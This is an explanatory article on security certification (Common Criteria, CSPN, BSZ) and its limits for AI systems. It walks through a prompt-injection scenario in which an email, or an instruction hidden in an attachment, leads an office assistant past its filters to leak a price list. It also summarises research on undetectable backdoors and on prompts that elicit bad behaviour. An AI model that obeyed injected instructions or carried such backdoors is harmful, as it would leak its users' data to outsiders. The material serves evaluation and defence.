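# Certifying the security of AI systems: declared functions and resistance to attack

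## How a product's security is evaluated and certified

A security certificate records that an independent body has examined a product and found that it meets a stated set of security requirements. For firewalls, operating systems, smart cards and many other products, the examination follows the Common Criteria, an international standard that ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, and its handbook for evaluators, ISO/IEC 18045. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 edition, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Laws and certification schemes have begun to require comparable evidence about AI systems. How well the procedure works for these systems depends on what evaluators examine, because programmers write a firewall's functions one by one, while much of an AI system's behaviour results from training.

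Owners of assets such as customer records must be able to defend the claims that their security controls are sufficient, meaning they would stop the threats if they worked as claimed, and correct, meaning they do work as claimed. Many owners lack the expertise to judge either claim, as Common Criteria (2022) notes, and do not want to take the developer's word for it, so they look for a product that someone else has checked. That check can focus on whether the product does what its developer declared or on whether skilled attackers can break it.

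### Who takes part

The Common Criteria handbook *CEM:2022* (2022) assigns the work to four parties. The sponsor requests the evaluation and makes sure the evidence is provided. The developer makes the product and supplies most of that evidence. The evaluator, who works for a licensed laboratory, examines the evidence and the product. The evaluation authority, usually called the certification body, runs the scheme, monitors the laboratory and issues the certificate. These parties must be separate entities to prevent undue influence, except that the developer may also be the sponsor.

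The standard sets no requirements for the competence of evaluators. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 19896-3, covers basic knowledge of the method, but according to Common Criteria it gives no way to assess whether an evaluator knows how to attack a particular type of product. The schemes have to judge that themselves, and they have long experience with smart cards but much less with assistants built on language models.

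### What the developer declares

A company that wants a security certificate for a product first has to define the target of evaluation (TOE), which is the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory will examine and the certificate will cover. For a firewall, which allows only traffic permitted by its rules to pass between an office network and the internet, the TOE might be version 4.2 of the software on one hardware model, with administration from the internet switched off.

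The boundary of a TOE can enclose one part of a product or a combination of several products. One example in the standard is a database application without the client software that normally comes with it. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, treats the choice of boundary as pragmatic. The security functions have to lie inside it, or the result means little, and the laboratory has to be able to do its work, which can depend on whether the source code is available. Each additional platform or configuration adds testing. Whatever the developer leaves outside the boundary becomes part of the "operational environment", which the laboratory does not evaluate.

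The developer then writes the security target (ST), which states the threats, assumptions and security functions against which the laboratory evaluates the product. For the firewall, the ST might state that outsiders will try to reach the office's internal servers, that the device stands in a locked room, and that it blocks and logs forbidden traffic. The threats, the assumptions and any rules that the user's organisation imposes make up the "security problem", and the developer has to show that the declared functions, together with the environment, solve it. The developer must set at least one security objective for each threat and justify every objective by a threat, a rule or an assumption.

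Evaluators treat the assumptions in a security target as true and do not test them. If the firewall's security target assumes that the device is kept in a locked room, the laboratory does not check the lock or count attacks that begin with opening the case. However, a developer can make assumptions only about the environment, not about how the TOE itself behaves, and evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product.

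Each function the developer declares takes the form of a security functional requirement (SFR), a statement of something the product must do for security. The standard lists SFRs in a catalogue with fixed wording so that readers can compare security targets. The catalogue, in Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), includes audit data generation (FAU_GEN.1), which for the firewall could mean recording the time and origin of every connection it refuses. Where the catalogue has nothing suitable, authors may write an extended requirement in the same style. For example, the firewall evaluation guidance from the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC) covers an extended requirement for filtering rules, FFW_RUL_EXT.1, in which "EXT" marks the extension.

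A developer can draw on a protection profile (PP), a reusable statement of security requirements for a type of product, written independently of any one product. A firewall maker could, for instance, adopt the profile for network devices. Representatives of industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities wrote that profile, and the supporting document for its version 4.0 dates from November 2025 (ND iTC, 2025). Buyers benefit because two firewalls that follow the same profile address the same security requirements.

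Besides describing the product, the security target sets how thoroughly the laboratory will examine it. It does this through security assurance requirements (SARs), which state the evidence and checks that justify confidence in the security functions. For example, a SAR could require the firewall's developer to provide a design description of the part that filters packets, and the evaluator to check it. Persson remarks that evaluations take time and effort because of the SARs, almost all of which call for documents that somebody has to write and somebody else has to examine.

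Developers seldom need to pick these requirements one by one. They can choose one of seven predefined packages, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which range from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). For example, a firewall maker that claims EAL4 must meet every requirement in the fourth package.

A product's evaluation assurance level (EAL) grades how deeply it was checked, not how secure it is. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) presents the levels as a scale that balances the assurance a buyer gets against the cost and feasibility of getting it, and Part 1 notes that assurance requirements play no role in covering the security problem. In an exaggerated example, one developer declares only a firewall's logging function, and the firewall passes at EAL5. Another declares logging, filtering and administrator login, and its firewall passes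 at EAL2. The laboratory checked the first firewall more deeply, but that firewall's certificate supports no claim about filtering. Higher levels require evaluators to try more demanding attacks, so the level has some bearing on resistance, but only for the functions that the developer declared.

### What the laboratory does

The evaluator first checks whether the functions declared in the security target address the stated threats, and whether the document is internally consistent. Every later check depends on the security target, so examining the product has little value until the document passes both checks.

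The evaluator reads the firewall's design documents and, at the higher levels, its source code, and checks that they account for the declared functions. The evaluator also reads the manuals and follows them to install the device, as a customer would. The evaluator then examines how the developer controls changes to the software, who can enter the building, and how the finished device reaches the customer. Persson mentions visitor logs as one kind of evidence for these checks. To test the functions, the evaluator then sends traffic that the rules forbid and checks whether the firewall blocks and logs it.

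Last, the evaluator attacks the product. Even at EAL1, the evaluator searches public sources for potential weaknesses, then runs penetration tests to try to get past the security functions. Common Criteria defines an exploitable vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can use to violate the functional requirements in the product's operational environment. A flaw that violates no declared requirement falls outside that definition, even if it might matter to a customer. The laboratory can also pass a product with a known weakness if only an attacker stronger than the developer had to anticipate could exploit it.

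Every item starts as "inconclusive" and ends as a pass or a fail, and the overall result is a pass only if every item passes. If an item fails, the evaluator writes an observation report that describes the problem and states who has to resolve it and by when. The developer can then correct a design error or supply missing evidence while the evaluation continues. Evaluators can use drafts to get an early view, but Common Criteria allows verdicts only on stable, formally issued versions of the evidence, so the process suits products that don't change much during the evaluation.

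### What the certificate states

The laboratory sends its evaluation technical report, with a justification for each verdict, to the certification body, which confirms that the work met the required standard and issues the certificate. A positive result means that the evidence satisfied all the assurance requirements. This gives the stated level of assurance that the TOE meets its functional requirements, but it is not a general guarantee that the TOE is fit for use.

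Common Criteria therefore advises buyers to check that the security problem in the security target matches their own, that their premises and networks meet its requirements for the environment, and that they install and run the product as the evaluated manuals prescribe. If they fail to meet any of these conditions, they cannot rely on the certificate's assurance, as when an office puts the certified firewall in an open corridor. Public catalogues of certified products make such mistakes easier, because they often list a product by its commercial name when the laboratory examined only part of it.

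The 2022 edition, the first major revision since 2017, put the predefined packages in a separate part and added a part on deriving more specific evaluation methods from the general ones. It also incorporated "exact conformance", under which a security target takes all its requirements from a protection profile. The laboratory atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023) gives 30 June 2024 as the last day for new evaluations under the previous version, with an extension to the end of 2026 for those that claim exact conformance. In May 2026 ISO/IEC published new revisions of Part 1 and the evaluators' handbook. The forewords list corrections and changes to terminology, conformance claims and the evaluators' individual work steps. None of the listed changes concerns machine learning.

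The new Part 1 keeps ISO/IEC's 2022 warning that unsuitable methods, irrelevant security properties or inappropriate products can lead to "meaningless evaluation results". This bears directly on AI, where most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a learned model is an inappropriate product or only needs other methods.

### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

To certify an AI system, a developer would have to draw the same kind of boundary, but around parts that a firewall does not have. The central part is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The training data are the examples used to compute the weights. They shape the system's behaviour but usually do not ship with the product. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives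 before the user's text. Input and output filters are separate programs, sometimes models themselves, that block or alter what enters and leaves the main model. Connected tools let the model take actions such as searching a database, running a program or sending a payment.

One company may train the model, another may write the system prompt, and a third may run the tools. The security target would have to state which of these parts are inside the boundary of the evaluation and which belong to the environment. Evaluators would assume that the parts in the environment work as intended, without checking them.

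Attackers can target any of them, and five terms cover most of the relevant attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output, such as a photograph with pixels changed slightly so that an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. Data poisoning means planting or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an attacker can plant one through poisoned data. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or a document, so that the model follows the text as an instruction.

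An office assistant built on a language model illustrates how prompt injection works. The assistant can read a company's mail, search its files and send messages, so employees use it to summarise long exchanges, find last year's contract or reply to a supplier. Tools connect the model to the mail server and the file store. The system prompt forbids sending internal documents to outsiders, one filter scans incoming mail, and another checks outgoing messages. An outsider can reach the assistant without a password by emailing the company. The email might contain an instruction to find the current price list and forward it to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction and the filters miss it, the price list is sent outside the company, even though the file search and the mail tool both worked as intended.

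## Conformance to declared functions and resistance to attack

A laboratory can test in two ways whether an outsider's email can make the office assistant leak a price list. It can send the assistant malicious emails that experts wrote beforehand, or its evaluators can study this particular assistant and write their own. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria supports both approaches. ISO/IEC TR 22216, a technical report on that edition, calls the use of prepared tests "specification-based" and the search for new attacks "attack-based".

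In a specification-based evaluation, the laboratory applies requirements and tests that a protection profile sets in advance. In an attack-based evaluation, the evaluator looks for flaws in the particular product and tries to exploit them. The laboratory checks the declared functions in both, and in an attack-based evaluation the results give the evaluator ideas for attacks. The two methods differ in who chooses the tests and whether the developer can know them beforehand.

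### Functions, correctness and effectiveness

The earliest widely used security criteria tied a product's functions to the depth of its examination. The US Department of Defense published them in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Each class prescribed both the functions a computer system had to have and the evidence evaluators had to see. Class C2, for instance, required individual logins and an audit trail, and class B1 also required data to be labeled by sensitivity. A developer who wanted a stricter examination therefore had to build extra functions, even if customers had no use for them.

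In 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which let developers declare their own functions and separately choose one of six levels of examination, E1 to E6. ITSEC also divided the examination into correctness and effectiveness. *IT security certification*, by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists design documents, functional tests, development tools and delivery procedures under correctness. To judge effectiveness, evaluators use analysis and penetration tests to find out whether an attacker of an assumed strength could overcome the functions.

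The Common Criteria grew out of ITSEC, the Orange Book and later US and Canadian criteria, and became an ISO standard in 1999. They keep functions separate from assurance, and their assurance requirements cover both correctness and effectiveness.

A function can be correct and still ineffective. Suppose the developer of the office assistant declares that the outgoing filter blocks every message containing the word "confidential". The filter may do so in every test and still let the price list leave the company if the word isn't on it.

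### Tests fixed in advance

The specification-based approach relies on exact conformance. The security target repeats the threats, objectives and requirements of the protection profile, and the developer only fills in blanks or picks options where the profile leaves them open. Attack-based evaluations mostly use looser forms of conformance, which allow the developer to add requirements.

According to a June 2021 ballot draft of the same ISO/IEC technical report, a body of experts writes detailed test steps and pass/fail criteria before any evaluation begins, so that, where possible, the evaluator has nothing left to interpret. Two laboratories that test the same product should then reach the same verdict, and buyers can compare products that went through the same tests. Large customers can also approve the test plan themselves instead of leaving it to a laboratory.

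Network encryption suits this approach well. A security target might list twelve cipher suites, which are combinations of algorithms that a device can use to protect a connection. The evaluator offers the device one suite at a time and records which ones it accepts. If the device accepts only nine, the declaration is false, and any competent laboratory would discover this. Patel (2026) uses this example in *SoK*, a survey of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, to illustrate how developers often copy claims from an older product or a specification sheet without checking them against the version they send to the laboratory.

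The drawback is that attacks the profile's writers did not consider go untested. ISO/IEC acknowledged this and recommended the approach when the main aim is to confirm that a product passes a known set of tests. Laboratories will not test for a new kind of attack until the profile or its supporting documents are updated. If nobody has written a profile for a type of product, laboratories cannot evaluate it this way.

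According to Patel, evaluators in profile-based evaluations do in practice look for some weaknesses beyond the predefined list, although ISO/IEC described an evaluator who works only from that list. They search public sources and run penetration tests, much as they do at EAL1, and assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The search depends on knowing what is inside the product. If a device contains an outdated encryption library that the developer did not disclose, the evaluator has no reason to look up that library's flaws.

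The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has replaced evaluation assurance levels with exact conformance to its profiles. These profiles matter commercially because US national security agencies can generally buy only products certified against them. International technical communities, including the one for network devices, produce similar profiles under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, through which more than thirty countries recognise one another's certificates within agreed limits.

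### Tests chosen by the evaluator

An attack-based evaluation usually follows an evaluation assurance level and works from flaw hypotheses. The evaluator lists potential flaws, drawing on the functional tests, the developer's documents, academic research and any other useful source, then plans tests to check whether each flaw exists and whether an attacker could exploit it. This work falls under vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), a family of assurance requirements with five steps of increasing rigour.

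Evaluators can fit their tests to the product. For example, ISO/IEC noted that software written in C tends to have different vulnerabilities from software written in Python. Evaluators can also follow up on something odd they noticed earlier, or use an attack that researchers published the month before. The developer cannot prepare for every test. This approach does not require a protection profile, so it can be used for new types of product, including what ISO/IEC called "disruptive technologies".

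The quality of the result, though, depends heavily on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and time. As Patel points out, the methodology can prescribe searching, forming hypotheses and testing, but it cannot prescribe the discovery of an unknown flaw. ISO/IEC answered that shared concepts, such as a points score for the effort an attack needs, make results repeatable, and that the national schemes make sure their evaluators work in similar ways.

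That answer is most convincing for smart cards. Banks and card companies wanted assurance about payment cards, and European schemes developed special evaluation methods for chips. BSI reports that laboratories have evaluated many smart-card chips, operating systems and applications. Evaluators of these products share a long record of known attacks, so they can more easily agree on what a thorough examination includes.

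Even so, evaluators have missed serious flaws. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how some chips generated encryption keys. An attacker could use it to calculate a private key from the public one. Some of the affected chips held certificates at high assurance levels, for which evaluators had judged them resistant to highly capable attackers. The case shows that specialists with mature methods can overlook a flaw in the functions they examine, though one case is not enough to estimate how often attack-based evaluation fails.

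According to Patel, exact conformance makes it easier for buyers to compare products within one category than assurance levels do, but it gives up the graded depth of evaluation that those levels offer. Patel considers it an open question whether the US and European practices will converge.

### Attacks within a fixed budget

Common Criteria evaluations can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. France and Germany also offer shorter evaluations that focus less on reviewing documents and more on attacking the product.

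France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, began its *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (CSPN, "first-level security certification") as an experiment in 2008 and made it permanent in 2011. According to ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023), the standard budget is 25 person-days within eight weeks, with 10 more if essential functions rely on cryptography. The total can range from 15 to 60 person-days.

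Germany followed in 2021 with the *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung* (BSZ, "accelerated security certification"). Its security targets are only about ten pages long, according to ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022). The two agencies agreed in 2022 to recognise each other's certificates, with some exceptions. Both schemes now follow a European standard, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022).

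A CSPN evaluator first installs the product and tests its declared functions, partly to learn how it works. The evaluator then attacks the product, changing the plan as findings come in. ANSSI's *Critères pour l’évaluation en vue d’une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) gives the example of an evaluator who manages to run code in a part of the product that has few privileges. The evaluator may then drop another test and look for a way to gain more privileges. Strong barriers between the product's parts would instead make several attacks that looked promising harder to carry out.

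Common Criteria evaluators accept the stated assumptions about a product's surroundings as true, but ANSSI gives CSPN evaluators more freedom to question them. A CSPN evaluator must not rule out attacks that pass through the surrounding IT systems, and may use a penetration test to show that the protection there is inadequate. The evaluator may also fail a product that has too many known vulnerabilities to analyse in the time available.

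The fixed budget requires strict rules. The sponsor may not change the product during the evaluation, may contact the laboratory only if the laboratory asks, and sees no results until ANSSI has validated them. Because time is also limited, evaluators have to start with the easiest attacks and may not get to the difficult ones.

According to ANSSI, a pass establishes that the product provides the functions in its security target, and that during the evaluation nobody managed to exploit a vulnerability that an attacker up to a stated strength could have used. ANSSI adds that no one can guarantee that a product has no exploitable vulnerabilities.

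### Where evaluations fail

Patel's survey covers both styles of evaluation, but mainly the US one. It draws on published security targets and certification reports, the standard itself, earlier research, and Patel's work as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel sorts recurring failures into nine classes.

| Part of the evaluation | Recurring failure |
|---|---|
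| Scope of the security target | The boundary includes parts that the developer cannot document, or excludes parts that customers rely on |
| Conformance to the profile | The product lacks something that the profile requires |
| Declared functions | The product behaves differently from its security target |
| Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The developer cannot account for components that came from suppliers |
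| Functional tests | Evaluators test easily accessible functions more thoroughly than others |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers take a limited search for a determined attack |
| Manuals | Administrators who follow them do not reach the evaluated configuration |
| After certification | The product and its settings change, but the certificate does not |

Patel traces seven of these classes to developers' decisions, usually made before the evaluation starts. The failures in vulnerability analysis and after certification result instead from the way Common Criteria evaluation works. Evaluators make a limited search for flaws in one fixed version, so better preparation by the developer can reduce these failures but not remove them.

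In functional testing, evaluators check one requirement at a time, and the prescribed tests do not cover how functions interact. In the price-list attack, the office assistant's file search and mail tool would both pass their separate tests, because the leak occurs only when an outside email causes the model to use them together.

Another difficulty is that security functions mostly have to prevent something, and a successful refusal is hard to document. A device that rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error has not passed the test, but on an encrypted connection the evaluator may see only that the device closed the connection, not why. Similarly, if an assistant fails to forward the price list, the model may have recognised the attack, or it may have been unable to find the file, in which case a slightly better email might succeed.

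The survey cannot show how common these failures are. Patel makes no claims about frequency, and the first-hand experience comes from one person at one laboratory. Patel also notes that vulnerability analysis is the area furthest from that experience, so the criticism of this area rests mainly on published cases and earlier research.

### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

The developer usually chooses the laboratory and pays for the evaluation. Security economists have long objected to this arrangement. In 2009 Anderson and Fuloria argued that badly aligned incentives can turn certification into "security theatre", and in 2012 Murdoch, Bond and Anderson described the conflict of interest as structural. A laboratory that finds many problems delays its client and adds expense, and the client can take its next product to another laboratory. Buyers would benefit from a tougher examination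 but have no say in choosing the laboratory.

Murdoch and his colleagues' main example was a certified device on which shoppers enter their card PINs. Patel recounts that an attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto an internal communication line. No evaluator had considered such a cheap attack, and the people who relied on the device could not read the certification report.

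The objection applies most directly to attack-based evaluation, where the laboratory decides how hard to look for vulnerabilities. With fixed tests, a laboratory has less discretion to favor its client, although a client may still prefer a laboratory that applies the tests leniently.

Certification bodies oversee the laboratories and make the final decision. ANSSI licenses a laboratory only after examining its ability to apply ANSSI's criteria (*Agrément des centres d'évaluation en vue de la Certification de sécurité*). It also approves the application, may take part in the evaluation, and can demand further work before it accepts the report. In Germany, BSI monitors every procedure and compares the work of different laboratories. For the shorter evaluations, the laboratory and the certification body agree on the budget in advance, which prevents a client from cutting the examination short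 if it goes badly.

These controls make it harder for a laboratory to skip work or hide a failure. They are less effective at ensuring that it searches hard for new attacks, because a reviewer may not notice that an idea is missing from a well-documented report. The agencies that describe the controls also run the schemes, and their accounts include no measurements of how well the supervision works. In both countries, the sponsor still chooses and pays the laboratory.

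### The office assistant under each approach

For a specification-based evaluation, a community of experts would first have to write a protection profile for mail assistants. The profile might require that the assistant search only files its user may open and log every use of a tool. It might also include 200 emails with hidden instructions, and a rule that the assistant fails if any of them causes it to send an internal document to an outsider. The laboratory would install the assistant as the manual prescribes and run the tests. A pass would justify this sentence:

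> Version 3.1 of the assistant, in its evaluated configuration, met every requirement of the mail-assistant profile and passed all of its tests, including 200 emails with hidden instructions.

Buyers can use the sentence to compare two assistants that took the same tests, but it gives no assurance about emails outside the 200 tested. Patel advises developers to run the published tests before the laboratory does, which is a sensible way to find mistakes in a firewall. The developer of an assistant could also train the model on the published emails until it ignored the instructions in all 200, but this would not show that it would ignore the same instructions in different words.

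In an attack-based evaluation, the evaluator would test the declared functions and look for weak points. Suppose the filter on incoming mail reads the text of a message but not its attachments. The evaluator might hide the instruction in an attached invoice, see that the model follows it, and then find wording that also gets the price list past the outgoing filter. If an attacker of the assumed strength could do the same, the assistant fails. If the evaluator's attempts all fall short, the certificate would justify a different sentence:

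> In 25 person-days, evaluators found no way for an attacker of the stated strength to make version 3.1 of the assistant, in its evaluated configuration, send internal documents to outsiders.

This is closer to what a company wants to know before connecting the assistant to its email. But evaluators with no experience of language models could report the same result after trying only obvious attacks, and a buyer reading only that sentence could not tell how skilled or thorough the evaluators were.

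The existing short schemes would fit the assistant poorly. BSZ covers networked devices and certain components for health-care networks and smart meters, according to BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)*. Under its 2023 procedure, ANSSI refuses products and technologies for which it has no established body of knowledge about attacks and defences. It allows a security target to include functions such as login, access control, encryption and logging, but not functions that detect or filter harmful content. The assistant's developer therefore could not declare the two mail filters as security functions, and the evaluator would consider them only as parts of the product that an attacker might exploit.

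## Why a model's behaviour cannot be listed like software functions

The office assistant's login page, file search and mail tool are ordinary software, and a developer can describe them as Common Criteria evaluators expect. The language model that connects them is much harder to describe. The difficulty starts with the functional specification, a document that lists the interfaces to a product's security functions.

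### One text field in place of many interfaces

For each interface, the developer states its purpose, how to use it and what parameters it takes. All but the most basic specifications also list the security-relevant actions that the interface triggers and the error messages it can return. Under the Common Criteria handbook, a developer who describes a parameter as an integer must also say what the integer means, such as the number of users currently logged in. Evaluators should be able to write tests from the description of each security-relevant action. They also use error messages to find gaps. If an interface can return a disk-full error but its description doesn't explain why it would write to the disk, they look for the missing action in the design documents.

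The developer then links every security functional requirement to the interfaces that enforce it. If an access-control requirement contains ten rules enforced by three interfaces, the evaluator has to match each rule to the interface that enforces it. At higher assurance levels, requirements are also traced through the design to the source code. For a firewall rule that blocks remote logins on port 23, the interface is the network connection, the parameters are the address and port fields of each packet, and the action is to discard the packet and log it. The evaluator can read the comparison in the code that checks the port number.

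The assistant's language model has a single interface, which accepts text. Describing the input as "text of up to 100,000 tokens" is no better than describing it as "an integer", because a reader can't tell from it what the text will make the model do. "An email to summarise" is more specific, but it is wrong for any email whose contents the model follows as an instruction. A refusal can't be relied on as an error message either, because it is also text, and a model can write that it cannot share the price list and then quote from it.

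Suppose a developer declares that an assistant refuses to reveal a password stored in its system prompt. In ordinary software, an evaluator would look for the check that enforces this. A model's program code contains no such check, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for every request. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from a European standards body, notes that this code is fairly simple and less prone to error than classical software. Failures come largely from the trained parameters and their interactions, which ETSI considers nearly impossible to test systematically.

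This also makes errors hard to correct. If a firewall fails a test, the developer changes the faulty function and the laboratory repeats the tests that the change could affect. For AI models, ETSI warns that developers may have to rebuild the model completely, and that improving one behaviour can make another worse. A laboratory could then no longer rely on its results from before the correction.

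ETSI attributes part of the problem to developers using machine learning for tasks that are too large or complex to specify fully, which leaves testers without a complete specification to test against. The office assistant has this problem even with a very short email. "Please send me the current price list" is a normal request from a customer but an attack from a competitor. No rule about the text alone can separate the two, so the developer would have to declare who may receive which document.

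### What a given number of tests can establish

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, can take (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different forms. Most of these are gibberish, but a laboratory cannot ignore them, because some successful jailbreaks contain strings of meaningless characters.

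A laboratory cannot try all these inputs, but it might test a random sample. If a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A laboratory that sees no failure in 10,000 random tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. With only the 200 prepared emails in the imagined mail-assistant profile, this upper limit would rise to about 1.5%, and even that would hold only if the emails were a random sample of those the assistant will receive.

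A failure rate of 0.0003 may be acceptable when errors happen by chance, but it is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At that rate, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and sending 10,000 emails costs very little. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion inputs, the laboratory would need three billion tests without a failure.

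An attacker also has no reason to choose emails at random. The failure rate is an average over the inputs that the laboratory sampled. A model that fails on 3 in 10,000 ordinary emails may fail on most emails written in one style, and an attacker who finds that style will use only that. ETSI advises testers to weight each test case by how likely it is to occur in use, which makes sense for a camera on a railway line but can mislead in security testing, because an attacker who learns that a very unlikely email works will send it deliberately.

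### Ordinary software is not tested on every input either

The number of possible inputs alone does not make language models different from firewalls. A network packet of 1,500 bytes can take 256¹⁵⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁶¹². Evaluators have never tried every input to a firewall, and firewalls still receive certificates.

Evaluators can check ordinary software with few tests because its code divides inputs into groups that it treats alike. If a firewall checks only whether the port number is 23, it treats every packet addressed to port 23 the same way, whatever else the packet contains. An evaluator who has read that code can test ports 22, 23 and 24 and reasonably expect every other port to behave like 22 and 24. Training gives a model no comparable list of groups. Two emails that ask for a price list in slightly different words may lead to different results, and the evaluator cannot use the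 design documents to find where the behaviour changes.

Ordinary software can also behave unexpectedly. A programming error can make a firewall treat one packet differently from similar ones, which is why evaluators attack products as well as testing their functions. The ROCA flaw in certified chips went unnoticed even though laboratories had studied the design closely. But when a firewall departs from its specification, it has broken a written rule, and evaluators can usually find the fault in the code. When a model misbehaves, there may be no such rule and no identifiable place in the code where the fault lies.

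### Proofs that cover all inputs

A mathematical proof could cover every input without running them one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied how hard it is to find such proofs for neural networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The verifier can check whether any input within stated limits produces an output within a forbidden range. If no such input exists, the network is safe in that respect.

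Each ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many for a verifier to check one by one. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

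Their proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses with three conditions each, and a solution must satisfy at least one condition in every clause. If each condition is 1 when true and 0 when false, a small part of the network can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − sum of the three conditions), which is 1 if any condition holds and 0 if none does. The network then adds the results for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if the puzzle is solved. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original argument and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

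These results concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. They showed, for example, that the networks never report a clear path when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Researchers have since extended proofs of this kind, mainly to show that small changes to an input do not alter the output. But engineers can write "close and on a collision course" as a set of inequalities, because distance, speed and course are numbers. No one has a formula for "an email that tricks the assistant into leaking a document", so there is no property for a verifier to prove, however much computing power is available.

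In principle, someone could determine a deployed language model's behaviour by running it on every possible input, because a finite network with a maximum input length has a finite number of inputs and finishes its calculation on each. Running all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them would be hopelessly slow. Sceptics sometimes make the stronger claim that no procedure could work even in principle, and cite Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1953 publication that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. His theorem does not settle the matter for a deployed model, because it covers programs that may run forever and accept inputs of any length.

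In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) worked out under what conditions an algorithm can always determine whether some input makes a transformer encoder give a particular answer. Transformer encoders read a text and return a single result, and are closely related to the networks in chatbots.

| What the encoder may do | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
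| Read inputs of any length, with the precision that theorists usually assume | No |
| Read inputs up to a fixed length | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete or harder, depending on how the length limit is written |
| Read inputs of any length, with a fixed number of bits for every number | Yes, but in general it takes at least exponential time in the worst case |

Deployed models have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits, so the lower two rows describe them more closely. An assistant that writes notes to a file and rereads them is less strictly limited, because its working memory can grow well beyond one input. For certification, a problem that takes a great deal of computation but is not impossible still leaves room for proofs about small networks and narrow properties. Sälzer and colleagues also point out that even when a problem is undecidable, a method can succeed in some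 cases and give up in others.

### Hidden behaviour and prompts that bring it out

The results so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the evaluator, but a supplier could sell a model with a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical test would find the backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes one backdoor that adds a digital signature check to an existing model. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Producing a valid signature requires a secret key. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, an evaluator who only sends inputs to the model will not find one that triggers the backdoor, however many tests the laboratory runs. An evaluator who could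 read the code might notice the check.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from an evaluator who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and finding the change would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simple training methods that rely on random features, but not for large language models. The result gives evaluators a reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof that a model has no backdoor, but it does not show that every model on the market could contain one of this kind.

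A backdoor that evaluators cannot find may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows how to remove one when the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. If the correct answer is a linear function f, for example, then f(x) equals f(x + r) − f(r) for any random r. The user can send the model x + r and r, then subtract the second result from the first. The model never receives x, which contains the attacker's trigger. With enough random queries, the user can recover the right answer even from a model that is sometimes wrong. Nobody knows how to break an email decision such as "should this document go to this person?" into random questions whose answers combine to give the right one.

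Prompts can also bring out unwanted behaviour that nobody planted. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part with a small weight. Each sentence in a prompt that fits the badly behaved part better than the well-behaved one raises the bad part's weight, much as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. The paper proves that if the two parts differ enough and the bad part's weight is above zero, some prompt makes the bad behaviour likely. The length of that prompt grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity, so training that cuts the weight from one in a thousand to one in a million would roughly double the length an attacker needs.

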